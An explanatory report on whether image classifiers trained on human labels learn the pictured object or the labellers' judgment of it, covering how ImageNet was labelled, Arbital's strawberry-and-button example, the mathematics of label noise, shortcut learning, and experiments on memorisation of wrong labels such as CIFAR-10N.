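# Whether an image classifier learns the object or the human labeller's judgment of it

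## How a picture gets its label

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "strawberry", "tabby cat" or "laptop". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers collect a training set, in which every picture has a label (the name of a class), and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers closely match the labels. The labels usually come from labellers, people who look at each picture and assign it a class. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise strawberries, or only pictures that a person would call strawberries. These are hard to tell apart on an ordinary training set, because people usually label strawberries correctly.

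Han, Choe and colleagues (2023), in *Neglected Free Lunch*, divide the process into two phases: labellers put labels on pictures, and then a network learns to predict the labels from the pictures. What drives the second phase is the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. For each picture the network spreads a total confidence of 1 over the classes. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the share that went to the label, averaged over the N pictures of the training set:

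L = −(1/N) Σ log p(ỹᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th picture, ỹᵢ is its label, and p is the network's confidence in that label. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers L.

This formula depends only on the confidence the network puts on the label. *Imperfect and uncertain labels* (2026), a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, gives the example of a picture labelled "lion". A network that puts 0.2 on lion and 0.8 on cat gets the same penalty, about 1.6, as one that puts 0.2 on lion and 0.8 on apple. The usual procedure thus treats each label as fully correct and as the only acceptable answer. The formula also doesn't include the animal itself, so if a picture of a cougar is labelled "lion", it penalises the network for answering "cougar".

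### The making of ImageNet

ImageNet is probably the best-known training set of this kind, and its makers documented how its pictures were labelled. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, set out to illustrate most of the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms ("synsets"), one for each concept. Their first version held 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 synsets. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to a smaller set, used in the 2012 edition of an annual competition that drew on ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of this set as 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 classes.

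For each class, Deng's team first queried search engines with the synonyms in the synset. Because the engines capped the number of results, the team also ran queries that added words from the parent synset, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet". They then repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate pictures per synset on average. By the estimate the team used, only about one search result in ten showed what the query named.

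The labellers who cleaned the candidate pictures were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each task, they saw the definition of one synset, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidates, and judged whether each picture contained an object of that synset, even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a close reconstruction of the task, in which at least ten labellers saw each grid of 48 pictures. As in the original, the instructions told labellers to avoid drawings and paintings.

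Several labellers judged each picture independently, and a picture entered ImageNet only if a convincing majority voted for it. The number of votes needed depended on the class. For each class, at least ten labellers first voted on a sample of pictures, and the ImageNet team used these votes to work out how confident to be in a given tally. Two votes in favour and none against gave a confidence of 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat", which fewer people can recognise. The team then collected votes on each remaining picture until the confidence passed a threshold. For some classes, the labellers never reached a majority on any picture.

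An independent group of people then checked pictures from a random sample of 80 synsets at different depths of the hierarchy, and Deng and colleagues report that on average 99.7% were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 errors in 1,500 of the competition's test pictures, the same rate, although later audits have found many more problems. Both checks, like the original labelling, relied on people looking at pictures, so they show that a second group of observers agreed with the first. This agreement is good evidence that pictures of cats are labelled correctly, but weaker evidence for anything that people tend to misjudge from a photograph.

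A finished label also doesn't record how divided the votes were, so a picture counts the same in the training set however many labellers selected it. In the 2019 reconstruction, labellers selected the original validation pictures (a set that the competition reserves for checking networks) only 71% of the time on average. Han and colleagues repeated the task on the training pictures with one labeller for each, and those labellers selected 86.7% of them again. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) shows pictures that all 36 labellers selected, which plainly fit their class, and pictures that nobody selected, some of which look mislabelled.

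*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that the search query determined each picture's proposed label before any labeller saw the picture. Labellers could accept or reject that label, but they never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. ImageNet was labelled this way because checking one proposed class takes less work than naming a picture from scratch, as *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) explains. When Tsipras and colleagues showed new labellers other plausible classes, again one at a time, the labellers approved another class at least as often as the ImageNet label for nearly 40% of pictures.

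An ImageNet label starts as a search term, and a majority of labellers then accept it for the picture. The label may therefore reflect more than the labellers' judgment. Someone who captioned a photograph of an animal on the web may have seen the animal in person, so the search term can add information that isn't in the picture. The search term can also introduce confusion. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found many tigers in the class "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat.

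### From the strawberry to the button

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital article, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, illustrates the general difficulty with a machine that receives only the pixels from a webcam. A teacher shows it a strawberry, wanting it to learn that a strawberry is one of the causes of these pixels. The machine might instead learn that this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry, and then it would treat a photograph of a strawberry held up to the camera the same as the fruit.

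A companion article, Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, adds the people. One person, User1, places objects on a pedestal in front of the webcam. A second, User2, watches and presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there. The article traces each label back through a chain of causes:

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 takes it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it → User2 presses the button

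We want the classifier to learn the concept of a strawberry, but the labels record User2's button presses. User2's judgment and hand correspond to the finger in the article's title. Several other concepts also sort the training examples well, including things that come from strawberry farms, things that make User2 think of a strawberry, and any event that ends with the button being pressed. Arbital adds that links in the causal chain closer to the button press should fit the labels better than earlier ones, at least for a system that can model them.

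In this report, X is the picture and Y is its true class, meaning what the pictured thing actually is, regardless of what anyone judges it to be. Ỹ (read "Y tilde") is the label, the class a labeller chose and the training set records. Cases where Ỹ and Y differ are called label noise, and their share of the training set is the noise rate.

When a labeller has only the picture to go on, the object (Y) affects the picture (X) and the picture affects the labeller's judgment (Ỹ), so the causes run Y → X → Ỹ. In this respect ImageNet is a harder case than the pedestal, because an ImageNet labeller has the same kind of evidence as the network, whereas User2 looks at the scene itself and could presumably walk around it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) ends with a dialogue in which two fictional students discuss this arrangement. One holds that in image classification "we predict human annotations"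 from pixels and hope that the machine imitates the labeller's thinking. The other replies that some labels have a different origin, as when the picture is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient. That label comes from the tissue and doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray.

When we speak of a picture's true class, we assume that the class has a reasonably firm boundary, and often it does not. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, collected 10,668 pairs of a picture and a label that contestants had submitted as likely machine errors. For 38.5% of the pairs, fewer than two-thirds of the labellers agreed on whether the label was right. The contestants had looked for hard cases, so the figure does not carry over to ordinary pictures, but some of the disagreement would have remained however closely the labellers looked. They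 need a rule, such as ImageNet's instruction about drawings and paintings, to decide whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goal-concept identification*, sets these philosophical doubts aside because some things are definitely strawberries and we are content with our sense of the word as long as nobody is trying to fool us. That sense of the word is enough for the cases below, where the question is always whether a strawberry is on the pedestal.

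| Case | True class (Y) | Labeller's judgment | Label (Ỹ) | Does the picture (X) show the true class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain strawberry | strawberry | strawberry | strawberry | Yes |
| Wax strawberry with a visible seam, which the labeller overlooks | none | strawberry | strawberry | Yes, by the seam |
| Perfect replica | none | strawberry | strawberry | No |
| Strawberry hidden behind a cup | strawberry | none | none | No |
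| Scarf, and a slip of the finger | none | none | strawberry | Yes |

Cases like the first row make up nearly all of a normal training set, but they cannot show whether a network has learned the object or the labeller's judgment. The replica and the cup cannot show this either, because a classifier computes its answer from X alone. If a replica and a real strawberry produce the same pixels, the classifier gives the same answer for both, and no amount of training will make it right both times. Someone who wants the button pressed has a motive to make such a replica. The scarf is Arbital's own example, in which User2 slips on a banana peel. Her judgment was correct and only the record is wrong, so a network that answers "none" agrees with both the object and her judgment. Only in the wax strawberry case would a network that tracks the object give a different answer from one that tracks the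 judgment, because the seam is visible in the picture but the labeller missed it.

### Shortcuts

A network may also have learned a shortcut instead of the object or the judgment. A shortcut is a feature, such as a colour or a background, that happens to accompany a label in the training set and that the network uses to predict the label. According to *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026), even large models that handle both pictures and text still rely on shortcuts.

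*Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a small experiment with handwritten digits in two classes, coloured so that in the training set colour predicted the label better than shape did. A network trained in the ordinary way was right on 87.4% of such digits. Its accuracy fell to 17.1% on test digits for which the link between colour and label had changed, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network that saw the digits only in grey reached 73.0% on the same test, close to the 75% that was the best possible without colour. No labeller would read a digit by its colour, so a labeller would not have made the first network's mistakes.

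Shortcuts in photographs are harder to establish. One influential claim was that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture where people rely on shape. The evidence came from artificial pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the surface of a chair. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that these pictures spread the texture over the whole background and force a choice between two cues. They instead removed one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the picture into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% under the same shuffling, and two networks with more modern training kept 62% and 65%. Texture now looks like a doubtful example of a shortcut, though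 the standard network still did much worse than people on the shuffled pictures.

Tsipras and colleagues note that many ImageNet pictures labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) also show a military uniform, which labellers tend to name as the main object. Networks still predict "pickelhaube", probably because uniforms are common in pictures with that label while the helmets are rare in pictures labelled "military uniform". The networks differ from people here without recognising the object any better, so disagreement with labellers doesn't by itself show that a network has learned the true class.

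Whether a network relies on a shortcut is a different question from whether it has learned the object or the labeller's judgment of it. Suppose a network has learned waterbirds from pictures with water behind them, and a researcher shows it a waterbird in a forest. A correct answer rules out reliance on the background. But any competent labeller would also call the bird a waterbird, so the answer doesn't show whether the network tracks the bird or the labeller's opinion of it. The two questions sometimes overlap, because labellers use backgrounds too. If they label a blurred bird over a lake as a waterbird because of the lake, the shortcut is part of their judgment.

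### Two tests

"The network learned the object" can mean that its answers match the true class rather than the labeller's judgment when the two differ. A behavioural test uses pictures where they differ and where the picture holds enough evidence to show the true class, then counts how often the network's answers match each. Such pictures are hard to find because somebody has to know the true class from a source other than the picture, for instance by cutting open the photographed strawberry. The pictures should also be new to the network, which may have memorised the labels of those in its training set.

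Even then a score can mislead. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a network relied on the background, nor does high accuracy show that it used the object. Its remedy is to change one thing at a time in a single picture, such as the background, the viewpoint or the scale. For the wax strawberry, the equivalent would be two photographs that differ only in whether the seam faces the camera. If the network's answer changes with the seam, it is using evidence about the object that the labeller overlooked.

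The other meaning concerns the network's activations, the many intermediate numbers it computes between the pixels and the answer. An internal test checks whether some pattern in the activations tracks the true class even on pictures where the answer follows the labeller. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations from pictures whose true class is known. If a network answers "strawberry" for both wax and real strawberries, but a probe on its activations reliably separates the two, the network has computed something about the object that its answer leaves out.

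A probe that finds the seam in a network's activations may reveal little about the network, because the seam is already in the raw pixels and a sufficiently powerful probe could find it there. The result means more if a simple probe succeeds on the activations and fails on the pixels. Even then, the network may not use the information to classify. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which the deeper layers of networks contained information about shape that the networks did not consistently use in classifying. To show that a network uses the seam, a researcher has to change the internal pattern that represents it and see whether the network's answer changes.

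Methods that use a network's internal representations are most useful when the labels give no help. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a training set of 2,066 birds in which the kind of bird and the background always go together. A network could fit these labels equally well by relying on the bird or on the background. The experiments therefore use the network's internal representations to try to control which one it relies on, then measure accuracy on the group of pictures where it does worst.

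The two tests can give opposite results for the same network. If its answers follow the labeller but its activations track the object, a user who sees only the answers has, in practice, a model of the labeller. A researcher who can read the activations may still be able to recover the object's true class.

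## What training on labels converges to

Training lowers the loss, and the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's confidence in each class equals P(Ỹ|x), the chance that a labeller gives picture x that class. This can differ from P(Y|x), the chance that the pictured thing belongs to the class.

### The answers with the lowest loss

Take one picture x and imagine that a large crowd of labellers each give it a label. Let qⱼ stand for P(Ỹ = j | x), the share of labellers who choose class j, and let pⱼ be the network's confidence in class j. When the label is j, the network pays −log pⱼ. This happens with probability qⱼ, so the expected loss on the picture is

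−Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ

A network whose confidences match the crowd's choices pays −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ. For any other network, the extra cost is

Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ / pⱼ)

which mathematicians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative. The proof uses the fact that log t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t = 1. Setting t = pⱼ/qⱼ for each class that some labeller chooses gives

Σⱼ qⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ) ≤ Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ≤ 0

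because the q's sum to 1 and the p's to no more than 1. The left-hand side is the extra cost with its sign reversed. The extra cost is therefore at least zero, and it is exactly zero only if pⱼ = qⱼ for every class.

Training pushes the network towards predicting which label the labellers will choose, and those predictions are only as accurate as the labellers.

The result assumes a network flexible enough to represent P(Ỹ|x). Simpler classifiers can fail even when the labelling mistakes are harmless in theory. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, cite a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that evenly spread mistakes can reduce some simple classifiers to guessing. The result also concerns an average over many labels, but a real training set usually has one label per picture. On such a set, a network gets the lowest loss by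 putting all its confidence on each picture's one label. Only experiments can show whether a real network averages over similar pictures or memorises the labels one by one.

### Mistakes unrelated to the picture

How far P(Ỹ|x) lies from P(Y|x) depends on the labellers' mistakes. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, describe these with a transition matrix T(x), a table of probabilities. Its entry Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that picture x, if its true class is i, receives the label j. Adding up over all the classes the pictured thing might belong to gives

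P(Ỹ = j | x) = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) P(Y = i | x)

In the simplest cases, T is the same for every picture, which is called class-dependent noise. A labeller then mistakes lynxes for cats at a fixed rate, no matter how clearly a photograph shows the lynx.

Symmetric noise is simpler still. A label is wrong with probability e, and all the wrong classes are equally likely. With K classes, the correct label has probability 1 − e and each wrong one has probability e/(K−1), so

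P(Ỹ = j | x) = (1 − e) P(Y = j | x) + e/(K−1) · (1 − P(Y = j | x))

= e/(K−1) + (1 − eK/(K−1)) P(Y = j | x)

The first term of the last line is the same for every class. The factor in brackets is positive when e is below (K−1)/K, so the class with the highest P(Y = j | x) then also has the highest P(Ỹ = j | x). This limit is 50% wrong labels for two classes and 90% for ten. If 40% of the labels in a ten-class set are wrong, the lowest-loss network given a clear picture of a strawberry has a confidence of 0.6 in "strawberry" and about 0.044 in each other class. Its answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.6 because that is the fraction of labels that are correct.

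Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, checked these limits by flipping more and more labels at random. A simple two-class model kept most of its accuracy until about half the labels were wrong. A small network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in ten classes, kept most of its accuracy until about 90% of the labels were wrong.

Above the limit, the bracketed factor turns negative, so the true class should get the lowest confidence. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested the extreme case by giving every MNIST training digit a wrong label, drawn evenly from the other nine classes. The trained network had learned to avoid the true class, and was right on only 0.5% of test digits, where guessing would give 10%.

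Real labelling errors are rarely spread so evenly. If a picture leaves no doubt about its class i, the sum reduces to row i of the table, and the top class stays the same as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. The top class can change more easily when the picture is ambiguous. Suppose a blurred animal is a cat with probability 0.55 and a lynx with probability 0.45, and labellers call a fifth of cats "lynx" but never call a lynx "cat". The label is then "cat" with probability 0.44 and "lynx" with probability 0.56, so the network with the lowest loss answers "lynx". Zhu and colleagues prove that the top class stays the same for every possible picture only when the wrong labels are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

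### Mistakes that depend on the picture

Under instance-dependent noise, T(x) depends on what the picture shows. For example, labellers might recognise nearly every real strawberry but also label most wax ones as real. Wei and colleagues found that human labellers' mistakes depend on the picture.

The overall noise rate is a poor predictor of how much wrong labels harm a classifier. If 5% of labels are wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly, the correct label is still the most common one for every clear picture. But if the same 5% are concentrated in a few kinds of picture that nearly everyone misjudges, the most common label for those pictures is wrong, and a network that reaches the lowest possible loss will misclassify all of them.

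Zhu and colleagues measure how much the labels reveal about a given picture with what they call relative signal strength:

M(x) = minⱼ [maxᵢ P(Ỹ = i | x) − P(Ỹ = j | x)] / [maxᵢ P(Y = i | x) − P(Y = j | x)]

The numerator is the lead of the most common label over label j, and the denominator is the lead of the most likely true class over class j. The minimum is the ratio for the class where the labels are least informative. In one of the paper's examples, a picture certainly belongs to the second of three classes, and labellers choose the three with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The second class leads the first by 1 in true probability but by only 0.6 − 0.3 in the labels, so the signal strength is 0.3. A network can still learn the right answer, but it needs more pictures. When the most common label belongs to the wrong class, the signal strength is zero.

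### The wax strawberry in numbers

Suppose a classifier has two classes, "strawberry" and "none", and some of its training pictures show what looks like a strawberry with a faint line down one side. The line is the seam of a wax strawberry in 98% of these pictures and a crease in a real one in the other 2%, and nothing else in the picture tells the two apart. Most labellers overlook the line, so 80% of the labels on these pictures are "strawberry".

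A predictor of the object has a confidence of 0.02 in "strawberry". Its expected loss on these pictures is −0.8 log 0.02 − 0.2 log 0.98, or about 3.13 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). A predictor of the labeller's judgment has a confidence of 0.80 and an expected loss of 0.50 nats. A third network misses the line, treats the fruit as a plain strawberry and has a confidence of, say, 0.99.

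| Network | Confidence in "strawberry" | Loss on a picture with the line (nats) | Extra loss per training picture if 1% show the line (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the object | 0.02 | 3.13 | 0.026 |
| Predicts the labeller's judgment | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Overlooks the line | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.004 |

Averaged over the whole training set, the loss is 0.026 nats per picture higher for the predictor of the object than for the predictor of the judgment. A network could reduce its average loss by about as much if it raised its confidence in the correct label from 0.965 to 0.99 on all the other pictures. Someone who watches only the average loss would hardly notice the difference between the two predictors.

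Training can still remove the correct answer even when that answer adds little to the average loss. A network that can recognise the line can change its answer for these pictures without changing its answers for the others. With cross-entropy, each training step moves the network's raw score for a class in proportion to the label (1 or 0) minus the current confidence. At a confidence of 0.02, this difference averages 0.78, so training raises the score until the confidence reaches 0.80.

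The third network may be the more common outcome. Learning to notice the seam would reduce its loss by only 0.004 nats per picture, about a sixth of the other gap, and that reduction comes entirely from the fifth of labels that are "none". If the wax fooled every labeller, noticing the seam would not reduce the loss. A network that answers "strawberry" to wax may therefore have learned how labellers respond to seams, or it may never have learned to notice them. Its confidence gives some indication of which, since a network that had learned the labellers' response would be less sure of wax than of plain fruit.

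Collecting more labels per picture does not solve this, because a majority vote reduces only the mistakes that most labellers don't make and reinforces the rest. If five labellers judge each picture independently, the vote lowers the chance of a random slip on a plain strawberry from 20% to about 6%, but it also raises the share of seamed pictures labelled "strawberry" from 80% to 94%.

### Two explanations for the same labels

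Now suppose we know only that 80% of labels for some kind of picture say "strawberry". The fruit may be real but half hidden by a leaf, so that a fifth of labellers miss it. It may also be a fake that fools four-fifths of them. With two classes, the sum over true classes is

P(Ỹ = strawberry | x) = a · P(Y = strawberry | x) + b · P(Y = none | x)

where a is the chance that labellers recognise a real strawberry in this picture and b is the chance that they mistake something else for one. The hidden fruit has P(Y = strawberry | x) = 1 and a = 0.8. The fake has P(Y = strawberry | x) = 0 and b = 0.8. Both give exactly 0.8. A million more labels would not separate the two cases, and the lowest-loss network has the same confidence in both.

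As the number of classes K grows, the labels leave more unknowns undetermined. For a single picture, the shares of each label give K − 1 independent numbers, but the true-class probabilities and the transition matrix together have K² − 1 unknowns. With ten classes, that is 9 known numbers and 99 unknowns.

Choosing between the explanations requires evidence or an assumption beyond the labels. Somebody could cut the fruit open. We could assume that labellers are right more often than not, which would give the right answer for the half-hidden strawberry and the wrong one for the wax strawberry. Or we could assume, as many methods that estimate T do, that T is the same for every picture in a class, but the wax strawberry is a counterexample.

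Zhu and colleagues turn this into a limit on every method that learns from labels alone. If the signal strength may be zero on a share ε of pictures, then for any such method there is some case in which its error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least ε(K−1)/K, where K is the number of classes, however large the training set. With two classes this is ε/2, the excess a learner would get by guessing on those pictures. Ordinary training that ignores label noise exceeds the best possible error rate by at most about ε, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Im and Grigas had reached a similar conclusion for two classes in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023), with a lower bound proportional to the amount of noise.

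Methods designed for noisy labels cannot do much better than plain training in the worst case. They can do better in practice, but only when they use assumptions or evidence beyond the labels.

### Do later causes always fit better?

Arbital's claim that later links in the causal chain always fit the labels better is half right for a classifier that sees only pixels.

Half of the claim holds, namely that training on labels favours predicting the labeller's judgment over predicting the object. By the derivation above, a predictor of labels has a lower expected loss than a predictor of the object wherever the two probabilities differ, and the same loss where they match. When labellers misjudge pictures with a visible seam, as in the wax example, the pixels contain the information needed to predict the misjudgment.

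Random slips in pressing the button change the network's confidence but not its answers. Suppose User2's finger slips on 1% of pictures, whatever they show, and records the opposite of her judgment. This is symmetric noise with two classes, so the lowest-loss confidence becomes 0.01 plus 0.98 times the chance that she judges the object to be a strawberry. Confidence then ranges from 0.01 to 0.99 instead of from 0 to 1. The network can learn that slips happen, but it can't tell which new pictures they will affect, so it gives the same answers as a network that models only her judgment.

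These slips add about 0.056 nats per picture to the classifier's average loss, even when her judgment is perfectly predictable from the pixels. A system with a second camera on the control-room floor might avoid that loss if every slip left a banana peel in view, which would gain it more than twice the 0.026 nats at stake in the wax example. A system's inputs therefore matter as much as its intelligence, since even the most intelligent system can't detect a slip that left no trace in its inputs.

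Some slips do affect what a network learns. If User2 tires in the evening and the evening pictures are darker, a network can learn to be less certain about dark pictures. A network can also memorise that a particular picture of a scarf has the label "strawberry". This lowers the loss on the training set, as Arbital's claim would suggest, but it teaches the network nothing about fingers or buttons and doesn't help it predict future slips.

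### Networks can fit any labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how easily a network memorises labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights still learned to give the random label for 100% of the training pictures. On test pictures it was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training pictures and 86% on the test pictures.

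A larger network also fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels on ImageNet, though Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the training procedure to make this easier. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted every label, but accuracy on test pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

A perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence that a network has learned either the object or the labeller's judgment. The finding remains central to debates about why networks work, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses it to argue that networks do well on new pictures even though the range of patterns they could fit is not simple.

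A year later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They kept all the correct labels and added random ones. On MNIST, a network with four convolutional layers reached 91% on clean test digits after training with 100 random labels for every correct one. Since a random label is right one time in ten, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, which made the noise rate 89%, just below the theoretical limit of 90%. On CIFAR-10, a much deeper network reached 85% with ten random labels per correct one.

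The two results are compatible if we distinguish the number of correct labels from their share. When Zhang and colleagues randomised more labels, fewer correct ones remained. Rolnick and colleagues held the number of correct labels fixed and found that it mattered a great deal. Their MNIST network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 with fifty.

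The same picture of a digit appeared many times in the training set, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones. This could have made the task too easy, because a network could average the labels of a single picture. Rolnick and colleagues checked this on a smaller set by putting the random labels on different pictures instead. The results were essentially the same, so the network must have averaged across similar pictures.

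They also tried uneven noise, with 20 noisy labels per correct one and some wrong classes more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. The transition matrix predicts this for clear pictures. But in all these experiments, the wrong label could depend on the true class and never on the individual picture.

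### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

Networks can memorise wrong labels, but they usually learn the common pattern first. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the networks had fitted all the training labels, then declined as they fitted the rest. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made networks slower to fit random labels with little harm to learning from real ones.

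Baygorrea and Gomes show the sequence in more detail in recent experiments. They mislabelled a chosen share of MNIST digits and trained a network for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), with ten runs for each noise rate. After five epochs, they checked how the network classified the mislabelled training digits.

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled digits given their true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy at epoch 200 | Wrong labels memorised at epoch 200 |
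|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.2% |

Early in training, Baygorrea and Gomes's network correctly classified most mislabelled digits, including those it had only ever seen with a wrong label. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorisation began around epoch 10. By the end of training, the network's accuracy on new digits was only slightly higher than the accuracy of its training labels. Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions to one type of network, two small image datasets and artificial noise.

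Something similar happens outside image classification. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on addition examples, some of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to give the correct sums even for these examples (5485 in this case), and only later memorised the wrong answers.

The usual explanation concerns how training steps add up. Each step averages the adjustments that a batch of pictures calls for. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, explains that random wrong labels call for inconsistent adjustments, which largely cancel, while pictures that share a class pattern call for similar ones, which accumulate. Rolnick and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Larger batches made their networks more robust to random labels. They then simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average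 effect on the loss. For α random labels per correct one and K classes, this loss is proportional to

−log p(true class) − (α/K) Σₖ log pₖ

The second term treats all classes alike, so it makes the network less confident without favouring any wrong answer. When the network was trained with this loss, accuracy did not fall as α rose.

Networks do not always learn correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks fitted the wrong labels first when every training step used the entire training set. This happened mainly in arithmetic tasks, but also in a small network trained on MNIST. The result fits poorly with the cancellation account, which would lead us to expect the largest batches to suppress wrong labels best. However, Rolnick and colleagues measured accuracy on test digits, not which training labels the network fitted first,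 so the two findings are not directly comparable.

Memorisation does not always make a network worse. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) randomised a fifth of the labels in a set of cat and dog pictures. The larger deep networks made the fewest test errors after they had finished memorising. Stopping early helps in many experiments, including those in the table above, but it is not a dependable way to recover the true class.

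A more direct remedy is to limit what the network can memorise. Zhu and colleagues froze networks pretrained to represent images and trained only a linear classifier on their output. The classifier's accuracy barely changed as they randomly flipped more CIFAR labels, while a full network trained on the same labels became steadily less accurate.

### When the mistakes follow the picture

All these forms of averaging depend on similar pictures getting different wrong labels. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) compares this case with mistakes that follow visible features. The researchers made several versions of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, each with 35% of the training labels wrong. For one version, they chose the wrong labels at random. For another, they trained a network to find the pictures that most resembled a different class and labelled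 them as that class.

| Share of the training set used | Test accuracy, random mistakes | Test accuracy, mistakes that follow features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 66% |
| 10% | 82% | 77% |
| 40% | 88% | 75% |
| 100% | 89% | 76% |

When the labelling mistakes were random, more data brought the network closer to the correct answers. When the mistakes depended on features of the pictures, accuracy stopped improving after the first tenth of the data. The extra pictures repeated the same mistakes, so the network got better at predicting the labels but not at recognising clothes. Dropout helped much less than it did with random mistakes.

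The harm was also harder to detect. The researchers checked each network on held-out pictures whose labels contained the same kind of mistakes as its training labels. The network trained on random mistakes agreed with 58% of these labels, and the one trained on feature-based mistakes agreed with 83%. Someone without clean labels would have preferred the second network, although it recognised fewer clothes correctly.

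These labels came from a network's uncertainty, not from people. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, raise this objection to artificial instance-dependent noise in general. They argue that noise built from a network's prediction errors imitates networks' mistakes, and that people may misjudge different images.

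## Labelling mistakes that networks reproduce

To study how people's labelling mistakes affect a network, researchers need pictures with two labels, one from an ordinary labeller and one they can trust. Wei and colleagues built two such sets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a set of the same size with 100 classes. The original labels stand in for the true classes. People made those labels too, but under better conditions. Students paid by the hour checked the search results for one class at a time, and the makers of CIFAR then verified the students' work.

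### Three labels for every picture

Each task in CIFAR-10N showed a worker ten pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and the worker chose one of ten classes for each. Workers had two minutes per task but took 47 seconds on average, or less than five seconds per picture. They earned three cents per task plus a possible bonus. Three of the 747 workers labelled each picture. Wei and colleagues wanted ordinary mistakes, so they never checked answers against the original labels and blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern.

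A single worker's label was wrong for about 18% of the pictures. Taking the majority of each picture's three labels halved the noise rate, to 9.03%. Wei and colleagues also built a set with a noise rate of 40.21% by choosing a wrong label for every picture that had received at least one. Building that set requires knowing the true classes, so ordinary labelling would not produce it.

The labellers' mistakes coincided more often than random errors would. All three labels agreed for 60.27% of the pictures, but all three were correct for only 59.79%. The remaining 0.48%, or about 240 pictures, received the same wrong label three times. If each labeller had erred on a random 18% of the pictures and spread the mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, we would expect three or four such pictures. Part of the excess comes from classes that people confuse in general, such as trucks and automobiles,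 which workers swapped at a rate of roughly 25–30%. So the coincidences alone don't show that mistakes depend on the particular picture.

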